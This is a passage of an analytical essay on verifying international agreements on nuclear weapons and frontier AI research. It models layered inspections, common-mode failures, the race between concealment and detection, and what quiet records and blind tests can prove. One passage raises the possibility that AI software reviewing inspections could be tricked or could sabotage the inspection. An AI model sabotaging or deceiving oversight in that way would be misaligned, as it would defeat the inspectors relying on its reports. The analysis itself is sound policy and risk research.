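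Dependence between layers can also make a regime stronger. To tamper with chips, a state needs people who can design, make or install the altered parts, and any of them might talk. An interviewee who had worked in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know about a change to a chip's design. Whistleblowers can therefore expose an attack on the chips as well as the violation the attack was meant to hide.

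Shared weaknesses do less damage when they are confined to one kind of evidence. It is reasonable to treat the six layers as two families, one technical and one human. Suppose 20% of each layer's misses are common to its family, and the two families are independent. Each family of three layers then misses 7.6% of violations, and the two together miss 0.57%. That is about eight times the rate for six independent layers, but lower than the 1.56% in the table, where a much smaller share of misses was common to all six layers.

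The regime described above does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely mainly on the human family of layers. Under the same assumptions as above, about four-fifths of its misses would have a shared cause.

### When another layer makes things worse

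After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints long passages of his argument, in which he identifies three ways redundancy can backfire.

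First, an extra component can destroy the others. Scott Sagan's example is an aircraft on which 40% of engine failures, such as fires and explosions, also knock out every other engine. If one working engine is enough to fly and each engine has a small chance q of failing, a single-engined aircraft crashes with probability q. With two engines the probability is about 0.8q, nearly all of it from failures that knock out the other engine. With three it is about 1.2q, which is worse than with one. Boeing used this type of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

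A traitor among guards is the equivalent of an engine fire. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* reports that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. A new layer of verification brings new insiders, and it puts new devices inside sensitive buildings that someone could use for spying or sabotage.

The second problem is shirking. Adding a spare hydraulic pump doesn't make the first one perform worse, but inspectors might put in less effort if they know that five other teams are checking the same thing.

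The third is overconfidence. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, four senior managers at the company that made its boosters first supported a delay because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that a second rubber seal would hold if the first failed, but the cold stiffened both seals. Similarly, a government that trusts its six layers might accept a shorter breakout time or spend less on its own defences.

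How much shirking matters depends heavily on assumptions. Scott Sagan supposes that one guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards then stop 84% of attacks, four stop 76% and six stop none. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Bunn replies that a proportional loss is more plausible. If each new guard makes the others 15% less effective, the share of attacks stopped peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. If the loss is 5%, six guards stop more than 99% of attacks.

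Bunn adds that having more guards can improve each guard's work. Guards who expect to be outgunned may run away, and a bigger force can require two people to be present wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe. He says there is no public data on the real curve and recommends measuring it with mock attacks.

A simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supports two of Scott Sagan's three hypotheses about how redundancy can backfire. Common-mode errors made the simulated system less secure as it gained guards, and shirking wasted effort and made those errors worse. Overconfidence did not make the system backfire. For verification, the risks a new layer introduces therefore deserve more attention than shirking by its inspectors.

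Every layer can also produce false alarms. Suppose each of six layers has a 5% chance a year of wrongly reporting a violation. If one report is enough to raise an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 26%. Requiring reports from two layers lowers this to 3.3%, but it raises the miss rate from 0.07% to 1.1%, because a violation that only one layer detects no longer raises an alarm. The very low miss rates calculated for layered systems hold only if governments will act on a single layer's evidence.

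More monitoring also reveals more secrets. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that a state which fears spying will restrict the data it provides. This leaves its rival less certain, so the rival asks for still more access. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year for a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive inspection. An additional layer may therefore lead the parties to give up part of the agreement it was supposed to protect.

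### The best number of layers

We can put these effects into the formula by supposing that each layer adds a fixed risk r of its own. With n independent layers, the yearly hazard is then

A × m^n + r × n.

In this example, A is 0.1%, the miss rate is 30% per layer and r is 0.001%. One serious false alarm every 250 years would produce this value of r at the illustrative chance of escalation.

| Layers | From missed violations | From the layers themselves | Total per year |
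|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.001% | 0.031% |
| 2 | 0.009% | 0.002% | 0.011% |
| 3 | 0.0027% | 0.003% | 0.0057% |
| 4 | 0.0008% | 0.004% | 0.0048% |
| 5 | 0.0002% | 0.005% | 0.0052% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.006% | 0.0061% |

The best number of layers is four, which gives a risk floor near 0.005% a year. A fifth layer would cause more harm than it prevented. If 5% of misses also share a cause, four layers are still best, but the floor rises to 0.0062% a year.

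This would be a good result for an agreement that has to last a thousand years. An annual hazard of 0.0048% is less than half of what the 90% standard allows, and it leaves a 95% chance of surviving that long. The chance falls to 62% over ten thousand years and to below 1% over a hundred thousand.

The floor depends mainly on r, the risk that each layer adds. If inspectors halve the miss rate of every layer to 15%, the best number of layers falls to three and the floor to 0.0033%. If they instead cut r by a factor of ten, the best number rises to six and the floor falls to 0.0007%. Once a regime has three or four working layers, its designers will usually gain more by making those layers safer, for example with better procedures for checking alarms, than by making them more sensitive.

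### Designing layers to fail differently

Defenders of redundancy can reply that designers don't have to leave diversity to chance. Knight and Leveson end with a version of this reply. They note that hardware designers who duplicate a part also search for failures that could affect all the copies, and change the design to remove them.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose using the distrust between rivals to create diversity. AI chips would carry a security processor that can prove how the chip has been used. Two blocs of countries that do not trust each other could each design and make their own processor, and every output would pass through both. The device would lock down if the two processors disagreed, so one bloc's secret back door would be useless without a matching one in the other bloc's processor. Aarne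 and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of the security measures from about 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip.

Using two processors protects well against sabotage but less well against honest mistakes. Both would follow the same specification, as all 27 programs did, so an error in it would affect both. They would also sit inside one tamper-resistant enclosure, though Aarne and Petrie suggest replacing it with several nested enclosures from different blocs. The processors cover only the chips that carry them, so they would not reveal a secret data centre full of older hardware.

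Random selection is a cheaper way to keep a cheater from planning around gaps in inspection. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in a thousand very thoroughly. If a state had tampered with 1,000 devices, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them was selected, whatever method the state had used. The state could not predict which devices would be tested unless it had also corrupted the selection process. The tests would still have to detect the tampering, and a method that fooled one laboratory might fool them all.

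To make a regime's layers diverse, its designers would need to list everything any two layers share, including suppliers, software, staff, laboratories and assumptions about how a violator would behave. They would give the layers to different organisations and draw evidence from different stages of a violation, such as buying equipment, recruiting people and using electricity. They would also need people to attack all the layers at once, because testing each layer alone cannot reveal a shared weakness. New layers should go first to whichever verification task is weakest.

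For six layers to come within a factor of two of the independent miss rate, shared causes could account for only about one miss in 400, compared with one in twenty in the earlier example. Showing that a regime had reached this level would be harder than reaching it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence when the required reliability is extremely high.

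Redundancy cannot provide a lasting exit while the layers keep sharing weaknesses, even if there are enough layers. On the schedule in which each stage lasts three times as long as the one before, inspectors would not need a seventh layer for 3,640 years, and until then missed violations would add only 1.4% to the cumulative hazard. But if 5% of misses had a shared cause, those misses alone would add 5.5% over the same period and another 0.0015% every year after that. To keep the total finite, somebody would have to keep finding and removing shared weaknesses fast enough for the shared part of the misses to shrink faster than 1/t.

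## When evasion improves as fast as verification

Removing shared weaknesses is harder when an opponent is looking for new ones. Cheaters find better ways to hide as inspectors get better sensors, and new technology may give more states, companies or individuals the means to cheat.

### The net rate of improvement

In the illustrative regime, missed violations create a hazard of 0.01% a year. Suppose that better detection alone would cut the miss rate by 5% a year, better concealment alone would raise it by 3% a year, and the number of actors able to cheat grows by 1% a year. For small percentages we can simply add and subtract, so the hazard falls by

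5% − 3% − 1% = 1% a year.

The lifetime risk is roughly the starting hazard divided by this net rate of decline, which here gives about 1%. If concealment improved by 3.9% a year instead of 3%, the net rate would be 0.1% and the lifetime risk 9.5%. At 4%, the hazard would never fall, and a catastrophe would be certain eventually. The inspectors improve equally fast in all three cases, so we can't judge from their progress alone whether an agreement is a lasting exit from the time of perils.

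If concealment improves faster than detection, the miss rate rises, but it cannot exceed 100%. It starts at 10% in this regime, so better concealment can raise the hazard at most tenfold, to 0.1% a year, which leaves a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. Growth in the number of actors has no such limit. If the ability to commit a violation spread from a dozen governments to thousands of small groups, attempts could become a hundred times as frequent, even if the miss rate did not rise.

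Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give an example in which a small change in the net rate at which the hazard falls determines whether the total hazard over all time is finite. The hazard is the product of a technology level, which makes the world more dangerous, and a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.9, the total equals only ten years at the starting hazard. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.1, the total is infinite, even though safety measures improve on the same schedule.

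### Allison and Herzog's model

Allison and Herzog model this kind of race for secret nuclear weapons programmes. They offer the model as a way to organise the problem, not as a forecast. Their Relative Advantage Index is P − D, where P scores how much technology helps a state hide a programme and D scores how well the rest of the world can find one. They set P at 20 and D at 50 in 2025, so the index starts at −30, a comfortable lead for the detectors.

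Evasion follows a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt)).

The ceiling of 120 is there because even a perfect design needs material and machinery. The growth rate g is 0.23 a year for slow AI progress (an early doubling time of about three years), 0.33 for medium (about two years) and 1.19 for fast (about seven months). The slow case assumes that AI models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, which the best models have already passed.

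Detection improves in steps, because governments have usually upgraded it after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, for example, led to wider inspection powers for the IAEA. In the standard case D rises by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, and then stays at 59. Allison and Herzog also consider a "moonshot", a large early investment that raises D by 12 points in year 1 and by 10 points in each of years 3 and 6, bringing it to 82.

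The chance of missing a programme depends on the gap between the two indices:

miss rate = 0.9 / (1 + e^(−κ(P − D))).

The constant κ sets how sharply the miss rate responds to the gap. It is 0.4 in the standard case and 0.6 with the large investment. When the two indices are equal, the miss rate is 45%. It never goes above 90%, because Allison and Herzog assume there is always a 10% chance that something gives a programme away, however good concealment becomes.

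The assumed rate is 0.05 attempts a year, based on about ten states that have the necessary technology but have not built a weapon, each with a 0.5% chance per year of starting a secret programme. This rate can be checked against the four major secret efforts uncovered since 1991. Two of them began before 1991, and the other two, spread over 34 years, give a rate of 0.06 a year. The true rate may be higher, because the check counts only discovered programmes.

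Multiplying the attempt rate by the miss rate and adding up over ten years gives the expected number of undetected attempts:

| AI progress | Standard upgrades | Large early investment |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Fast | 0.40 | 0.39 |

An expected number of 0.40 means a 33% chance of at least one undetected attempt in the decade, if attempts are independent.

The large investment is almost useless in the fast case because evasion overtakes detection so early. This happens after about 13 months with standard upgrades and about 17 with the large investment, which therefore delays it by only about four months. By the second upgrade, in year 3, evasion is at 105 points, above the 82 that detection will eventually reach.

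Those figures hold the attempt rate fixed. In another version, states notice when hiding becomes easy and make up to four times as many attempts, with most of the increase coming once evasion is about 40 points ahead. Allison and Herzog report 1.44 undetected attempts in ten years for fast AI progress in this version, or a 76% chance of at least one. The large investment lowers the number of undetected attempts to 0.90. It helps more here than in the table because narrowing the gap discourages some attempts, even when inspectors would miss most of the attempts that remain.

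### After the tenth year

With slow AI progress, the large investment looks like a complete success only because the calculation stops at year 10. Allison and Herzog report that evasion never overtakes detection in this case, but by their own formula it does so at year 10.3, when e^(−0.23t) falls to 0.093 and P reaches 82. The miss rate is under 1% in year 9, about 20% in year 10 and almost 90% by year 12.

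After that, the miss rate settles near 90% in every scenario with a fixed attempt rate, as evasion approaches 120 and detection stays at 59 or 82. At 0.05 attempts a year, 0.045 go undetected each year, or 4.5 a century. In the slow case, the expected number of undetected attempts over the first hundred years is about 4.2 with standard upgrades and 4.0 with the large investment. The investment delays this outcome by about four years, and its benefit stops growing once those years are over.

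If states respond to the gap, slow AI progress doesn't protect us for long either. Allison and Herzog note that evasion never gets 40 points ahead in the slow case, but this is true only within their ten-year period. With standard upgrades, evasion reaches that lead before year 14, and in the long run states would make about 0.18 attempts a year instead of 0.05.

Detection could still overtake evasion if inspectors kept improving after year 6 or 7, and the assumption that they stop is as artificial as the ten-year limit. If standard upgrades continued at nine points a decade, detection would pass evasion's ceiling around year 78, after about three undetected attempts. Each further decade would divide the miss rate by about 37. If the large investment continued at 32 points a decade, detection would overtake evasion again around year 20 in the slow case.

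Once ahead, the detectors would need to extend their lead only slowly. For the hazard to have a finite sum with κ at 0.4, the lead has to grow by slightly more than six points each time the regime's age grows tenfold. Sustaining that growth depends on evasion having a ceiling and detection having none, but Allison and Herzog themselves expect physical and practical limits on surveillance. If both sides have ceilings, the long-run miss rate depends on which ceiling is higher. Their index numbers can't be used to determine this, because they chose the figure of 120 themselves.

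### Checking the equations

Two statements in the article conflict with the rest of it. Equation 2, the first version of the detection formula, has the wrong sign. At the starting gap of −30, where detectors are far ahead, it would give them about six chances in a million of finding a programme. It would also make faster evasion look safer, with about 0.3 undetected attempts in the slow case and 0.05 in the fast one. Equation 5, which adds the 10% detection floor, has the right sign. Integrating it numerically comes within 0.01 of every figure in the table, so the error appears to be a misprint that did not affect those results. (For fast progress with opportunistic cheating, the printed equations give about 1.34 instead of 1.44.)

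The other problem is Allison and Herzog's claim that raising the detection floor from 10% to 15% halves the ten-year risk when AI progress is fast. Equation 5 multiplies the miss rate by one minus the floor, so raising the floor to 15% changes this factor from 0.90 to 0.85 and lowers the risk by about 6%. Halving the risk would require a floor of 55%. The results in their appendix are consistent with the smaller effect, since lowering the floor from 25% to 5% raises risk by about a quarter.

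The starting miss rate also looks too low. Allison and Herzog say they chose κ to match the IAEA's target of 90% detection, but at a gap of −30 the formula gives a miss rate of about one in 180,000. It gives 90% detection only when the detectors' lead has shrunk to about five points. If inspectors missed 10% of programmes from the beginning, there would be 0.05 undetected attempts over ten years even if evasion made no progress, rather than the 0.00 in the table.

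The model gives the rate of undetected attempts, only some of which end in catastrophe. If 2% do, as in the illustrative regime, the long-run rate of 0.045 undetected attempts a year gives a hazard of 0.09% a year and a 41% chance of surviving a thousand years. If 0.1% do, which may be more realistic for nuclear warheads, the hazard is 0.0045% a year and the chance of surviving is 96%. Losing the race with evasion almost completely could therefore be disastrous under some agreements but tolerable under those where missed violations rarely end in catastrophe.

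### Would a richer world pay for enough safety?

Detection stays ahead of evasion in the long run only if someone keeps paying to upgrade it. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, the first version of his work with Trammell, offered a reason to expect that someone will. We may be in a time of perils because we are advanced enough to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Risk would then rise and later fall as the world gets richer, as some kinds of pollution have. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve.

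In the 2024 version, technology grows at a steady rate and raises the most that people could consume. A planner chooses the fraction x that they actually consume, and they give up the rest for safety, through spending or through bans on risky products. If A is the level of technology, the hazard is proportional to

A^α × x^β.

Here α measures how strongly technology raises the risk and β how strongly restraint lowers it. The planner gives up consumption until the last 1% given up is worth as much as the safety it provides. While people are poor, no sacrifice is worthwhile and the risk rises with technology. As they get richer, 1% of consumption matters less to them, while the loss from a catastrophe does not shrink, so the planner accepts less and less risk.

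Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if β is greater than α. Otherwise, new technology creates danger faster than the wealth it brings can remove it, unless consumption keeps shrinking. This is the net-rate condition in economic form, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume it holds.

Each doubling of consumption must also add less to welfare than the one before. If every doubling adds the same amount, the hazard falls only as 1/t, and catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence that people behave as if each doubling adds less.

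In the worked example, the hazard is 0.1% a year today, rises for about 25 years and then falls, eventually by 0.4% a year. The chance of surviving for ever is about 65%. At the long-run rate, after about 60 years of restraint people give up half of what they could consume, and after about 190 years they give up nine-tenths. Their actual consumption still rises because of growth of 2% a year.

The growth also has to continue. If it stopped a thousand years after the peak, the hazard would stay at about one in 33,000 a year. In this model, a fixed level of technology carries a fixed hazard, so complete stagnation makes eventual catastrophe certain. That is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster growth usually lowers the total risk. Their newer paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), finds that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high.

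In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calls the 2020 version of this argument one of the best for the time of perils hypothesis, but he doubts it for several reasons. One is that it treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas most people who think the risk is high worry about technologies such as engineered pathogens. The 2024 version largely meets this objection because its hazard rises with technology.

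Thorstad also points out that money and labour may not be enough without new safety technology, which can bring its own dangers. The newer model does not cover this possibility, because giving up consumption always lowers risk in it. The extra layer of verification discussed earlier, which causes more harm than it prevents, is a counterexample.

His objection about politics is the most serious one for verification. The result depends on optimal policy, but safety is a global public good, so each country would rather let others pay for it. The planner in the model can care very little about the distant future and still make humanity safe, which answers the common worry that politicians are too short-sighted. But that planner acts for everyone, and rivals who need a verification regime have no such planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or even reverse their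 result.

The model also leaves out opponents. Growing wealth pays for better inspections, but a government that wants to cheat can spend its share of the growth on better concealment. Growing wealth helps verification only if an extra dollar buys more detection than concealment, or if the parties who want the agreement to work become richer than those who want to break it.

### Violations that need few resources

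Spending more on inspections achieves little if a violation leaves hardly any evidence. Nuclear weapons programmes need fissile material, which takes large installations to make. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers an agreement to stop research that would make the most advanced AI more capable. This research can be done on a much smaller scale.

Scher cites a 2025 study of the new techniques behind two leading AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers worked out about half of these techniques with less computing power than that of eight H100s, a common type of data-centre chip. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

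Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at full scale, so researchers still have to test them there. Large tests need many more chips and are easier to detect. Scher therefore puts great value on reviewing training runs on known, monitored clusters. A secret project might develop a new method on a few chips, but inspectors could recognise it when somebody tried to use it on a large monitored cluster. This review would not stop a state that had also built a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

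The number of capable actors is small today, but it is the term in the net rate that could change most suddenly. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable AI. He also expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. AI systems are easy to copy, so access to chips and to a capable enough model would then limit the number of actors, instead of a rare human skill.

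Criminal law, by contrast, would lower the attempt rate. Scher informally estimates that banning the research would cut worldwide effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. But this reduction would happen only once. If the number of capable actors then doubled every five years, that growth would cancel out a tenfold reduction in about 17 years.

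### When inspectors have less time to respond

Growth in computing power can also raise the miss rate, even if inspectors and cheaters keep using the same methods. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI, so the visible gap between them stays the same, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs only 5.7.

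Suppose inspectors have the same chance of discovering a secret programme each month, and initially fail to discover 10% of programmes before the follower catches up. At the same monthly rate of discovery, they would miss 33% after two years. To keep the miss rate at 10%, they would have to raise their monthly rate of discovery by about 45% each year.

Gan asks the less demanding question of how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive. With his illustrative payoffs, a 32% chance of detection is enough at the start, although a country that cheated anyway would then go undetected about two times in three. The countries will pay for monitoring only while it costs less than they gain from cooperating, which in his example lasts 18.9 months. Halving the cost extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents an agreement from the beginning.

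More evenly matched rivals have even less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but the window shrinks regardless of the payoffs because computing power grows. In his model, an agreement that also froze the stock of chips would keep the window open.

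### The case that AI favours the verifier

AI can also improve inspections, and is already used for some of them. Allison and Herzog report that the organisation preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, combining evidence from seismic waves, sound and radioactive particles. Intelligence agencies use pattern recognition to look for illicit purchases in trade, shipping and financial records. The IAEA is testing AI for remote monitoring. Limited time and staff have always forced inspectors to check only a sample of the evidence, and software that can examine every image and record partly removes that limit.

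A more important advantage may be that AI can inspect without revealing as much. As Scher suggests, automated reviewers could read all of a company's code and research records and report only whether they had found a forbidden experiment. Similar software could check what people ask AI models to do on monitored chips. This would make states less likely to restrict inspections for fear of spying. Closely monitoring AI systems also raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring human researchers, so inspectors might gain access as AI takes over the research.

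But the parties would have to trust the reviewing software. Scher notes that it must be competent and impossible to trick, and must not sabotage the inspection. Inspectors would also need proof that it had examined everything it was supposed to. If both sides relied on the same model, one flaw could defeat inspections at every site at once.

Some evidence also suggests that states will be slow to exploit new technology for cheating. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery argues that states may struggle to fit new technologies into nuclear programmes, as complexity and weak institutions have held them back before. Replying to him, Allison and Herzog argue that AI differs from earlier equipment because ordinary commercial products make it available everywhere and can supply some of the missing expertise. This seems right for design work, but a state still has to produce the fissile material.

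Slow institutions are the verifier's main handicap. Companies improve general-purpose AI because customers pay for it, and a would-be cheater can use the improvements at once. Inspectors need specialised tools, and Allison and Herzog warn that promising ones can sit unused for years while governments argue over sovereignty, secrecy and testing. States could avoid part of this delay by agreeing in advance that a standing technical body may adopt new methods without renegotiating the treaty, which is close to what Allison and Herzog recommend.

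AI therefore probably helps the verifier most at declared sites, where inspectors have access and far more data than people can read, and helps the cheater most where a small hidden project is enough. Since a cheater will choose the easiest route, a verifier who falls behind on small projects cannot make up for it with faster progress at declared sites. Verification has a better chance of staying ahead of evasion if every dangerous violation requires a large facility at some stage, such as an enrichment plant or a data centre.

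## What evidence could show that the risk is small enough

Finding no violations doesn't show that a verification regime is keeping ahead of evasion, because inspectors would find none whether nobody cheated or every cheater evaded them. A catastrophe would reveal which was true, but too late for the evidence to be useful.

### What a quiet record proves

Suppose a regime has run for T years without a catastrophe, at a constant yearly hazard h. The chance of this is e^(−hT), which falls to 5% when hT is about 3. Any hazard above 3/T would therefore have caused a catastrophe at least 95% of the time, so 3/T is called the 95% upper bound on the hazard. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. After 100 operations without a disaster, a surgeon should still allow for a risk of up to 3% per operation.

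Applied to treaties, the rule means that a quiet century rules out only hazards above 3% a year. A 90% chance of surviving a thousand years requires a hazard of roughly 0.01% a year, and bringing the bound down that far would take 30,000 quiet years. A regime ten times as dangerous, at 0.1% a year, would still have a 90% chance of a quiet century, which is why the four paths that started at 0.02% looked so alike at first.

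Our longest record of a catastrophe not happening is the survival of our own species. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculate that if the yearly chance of natural extinction had been above one in 87,000, humans would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of lasting 200,000 years. Counting from the emergence of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the limit to one in 870,000 a year, or about one in 8,700 a century, which is close to Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 for natural risks. But we can't use this record to bound the risk from dangers our ancestors never faced, such as a treaty violation.

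No one can look back on their own extinction, so all observers find that their species has survived, however dangerous its past was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this distorts their upper bound on extinction risk. In their simplest model, accounting for it raises the bound by at most a factor of about two. Survivors in a very dangerous world would usually have become able to study their past unusually early, so they would see a short record. The record would be uninformative only if developing that ability took a very long and nearly fixed time, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find implausible.

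Software engineers met the same limit when they tried to prove that critical programs were safe. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of another t hours without one at

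t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If a system has run for some time without failure, the chance that it will run for that long again without failure is always one half. An observer must therefore watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to expect an even chance of a billion more.

By the same formula, a regime that has had 100 quiet years has a 9% chance of another thousand, and it would need 9,000 quiet years to raise that chance to 90%. This is less than the 30,000 years given by the rule of three because the formula averages over all possible hazard rates, while the rule uses the worst plausible one. Airlines can add up the flight hours of a thousand aircraft, but humanity has only one civilisation to observe.

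Repairs shorten the record further. Littlewood and Strigini point out that fixing a fault may introduce a new one, and only another long period without failure can show that it didn't. A verification regime that replaces its sensors and procedures every decade may never build up a long record under any one arrangement. Anyone who is confident after a short record must have been nearly as confident before it. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who gives a system an even chance of lasting a million hours after a thousand-hour test must have essentially believed this before the test.

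### Learning that the risk is low

As Tarsney noted, the hazard we expect can fall even if the true hazard never changes. Suppose we think a regime's constant annual hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 0.001%. A year without catastrophe is slightly less likely under the higher hazard, so each such year shifts our credence towards the lower one. By Bayes' rule, the odds after T years are the original odds multiplied by the ratio of the chances of surviving T years under each hypothesis.

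| Quiet years | Credence in 1% a year | Expected hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50% |
| 100 | 27% | 0.27% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.0076% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.001% |

After 500 years, the expected hazard is 66 times lower than at the start. This rapid decline depends on how far apart the hypotheses are. If they were instead 0.01% and 0.001% a year, 500 quiet years would lower our credence in the higher hazard only from 50% to 49%.

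Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that this kind of learning can make longer survival predict a longer future even when the true hazard is rising. Suppose both hazards in the table grew by 1% a year. After a century, each would be 2.7 times its starting level, but the expected hazard would have fallen from 0.50% to 0.41%, because a century of survival would have made the more dangerous hypothesis much less likely. A government could therefore honestly report that its confidence in a regime was growing even while the regime was getting worse.

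If the hazard is constant and above zero, learning from quiet years also cannot make our exit from the time of perils permanent. For Littlewood and Strigini's observer, the expected hazard after t quiet years is 1/t, which falls too slowly for its sum over all future years to be finite. We can give some chance to surviving forever only if we think the hazard itself may be falling fast enough, or may be exactly zero.

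Evidence that a hazard is zero is different from evidence that it is small. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes good programming practice as evidence that a program has no faults, not as evidence for any particular failure rate. For a treaty, the equivalent would be a reason to think that a forbidden weapon is physically impossible, or that nobody can build it without a plant too large to hide.

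### Why the average hazard misleads

Uncertainty about the hazard also makes its average a poor guide to the long term. Suppose we give 10% credence to a risk of 0.01% a century and 90% to a risk of 1%. By Thorstad's formula, the future is worth 9,999 centuries at the lower risk and 99 at the higher one, so its expected value is

0.1 × 9,999 + 0.9 × 99 ≈ 1,089 centuries.

The average risk is 0.901% a century, and a future at that constant risk is worth only 110.

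The average risk gives the correct chance of catastrophe for the next century, 0.901%. It overstates the risk in later centuries because the dangerous worlds mostly end early, so safer worlds make up more of the survivors. The chance of surviving 100,000 years is about 9%, whereas a constant risk of 0.901% a century would make it about 0.01%. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* recommends extrapolating yearly forecasts with "exchangeable" models for a similar reason. These models can treat the years as sharing one unknown hazard, rather than as independent events with a known risk.

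People can abuse the correct calculation, though. Adding just 1% credence in a risk of one in a million per century adds about 10,000 centuries to the expected value, so an optimist can make almost any agreement look very valuable by giving a small credence to near-zero risk. A horizon standard is much harder to inflate, because the same 1% credence can raise the chance of surviving to a chosen date by at most one percentage point.

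Being deliberately pessimistic about the risk does not solve the problem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in further calculations, and advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative". After a century without a catastrophe, the upper bound is 3% a year. If that were the true risk, humanity would have only a 5% chance of surviving another century. A government that used this bound for a treaty and a best guess for the alternative might reject the treaty only because it had estimated the treaty's risk more cautiously.

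### Testing the inspectors

Inspectors can learn much faster from staged violations than from waiting for real ones. In a blind test, someone hides a dummy component or falsifies records without telling the inspectors, then checks whether they notice. If inspectors miss 1% of violations, the chance that they detect 300 in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Three hundred straight detections therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate for such violations is below 1%. Running 300 tests would take ten years at thirty a year, while waiting for 300 real attempts would take 6,000 years if one occurred every twenty years.

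Stricter targets need proportionally more tests. In the earlier example, an agreement on something that could kill everyone needed a miss rate of no more than one in 500, and showing this would take about 1,500 detections in a row. Showing a miss rate of no more than 1% takes 300 tests with no misses, or about 475 with one miss, provided the inspectors keep the same methods. If they change their methods after the miss, as they should, the earlier results no longer fully apply.

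A cheater can also choose methods that the tests don't cover. Littlewood and Strigini note that test results predict a program's reliability only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use. Nobody can draw a representative sample of violations that governments have yet to invent. In the earlier example, six layers missed 0.02% of clumsy violations and 18% of expert ones, so a long series of tests using clumsy violations could make a weak regime look reliable.

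Faster testing would not solve this problem. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubts about whether the test equipment is trustworthy then become more important. A realistic test of the most worrying violation, a secret plant or data centre, would require building a large facility and keeping it secret for years. Even a perfect set of tests would measure only the miss rate. We would still need other evidence about how often states will try to cheat, whether a missed violation would end in catastrophe, and when the treaty might collapse.

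### Counting the programmes that came to light

Real violations avoid this artificiality, but we know only about the ones that somebody exposed, such as the secret nuclear programmes of Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria. As Allison and Herzog recount, the inspection system largely missed Iraq's extensive programme until 1991. North Korea's activities in the early 1990s showed how hard it was to check that a state had declared everything. Later discoveries about Iran and the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan showed that inspectors could not rely on visits to declared sites. Israel destroyed Syria's secret reactor in an air strike in 2007.

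Four exposed programmes mean at least four attempts. If the world exposes 90% of such programmes, there were probably four or five. If it exposes half, there were about eight, and if it exposes a fifth, about twenty. The list is consistent with all of these, so it gives a minimum for the attempt rate but no estimate of the miss rate. Exposure may also come too late to matter. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, more than a decade after inspectors had found discrepancies in its declaration.

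Comparing the results of two separate searches can show roughly how many violations both missed. Suppose inspectors find 20 violations, intelligence agencies find 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The agencies found half of what the inspectors found, so they probably found about half of everything, which suggests 30 violations in total. The two lists together contain 25, so both missed about five. This method assumes that the searches are independent. If some violations are hard for everyone to find, they will appear on neither list, and the estimate will be too low.

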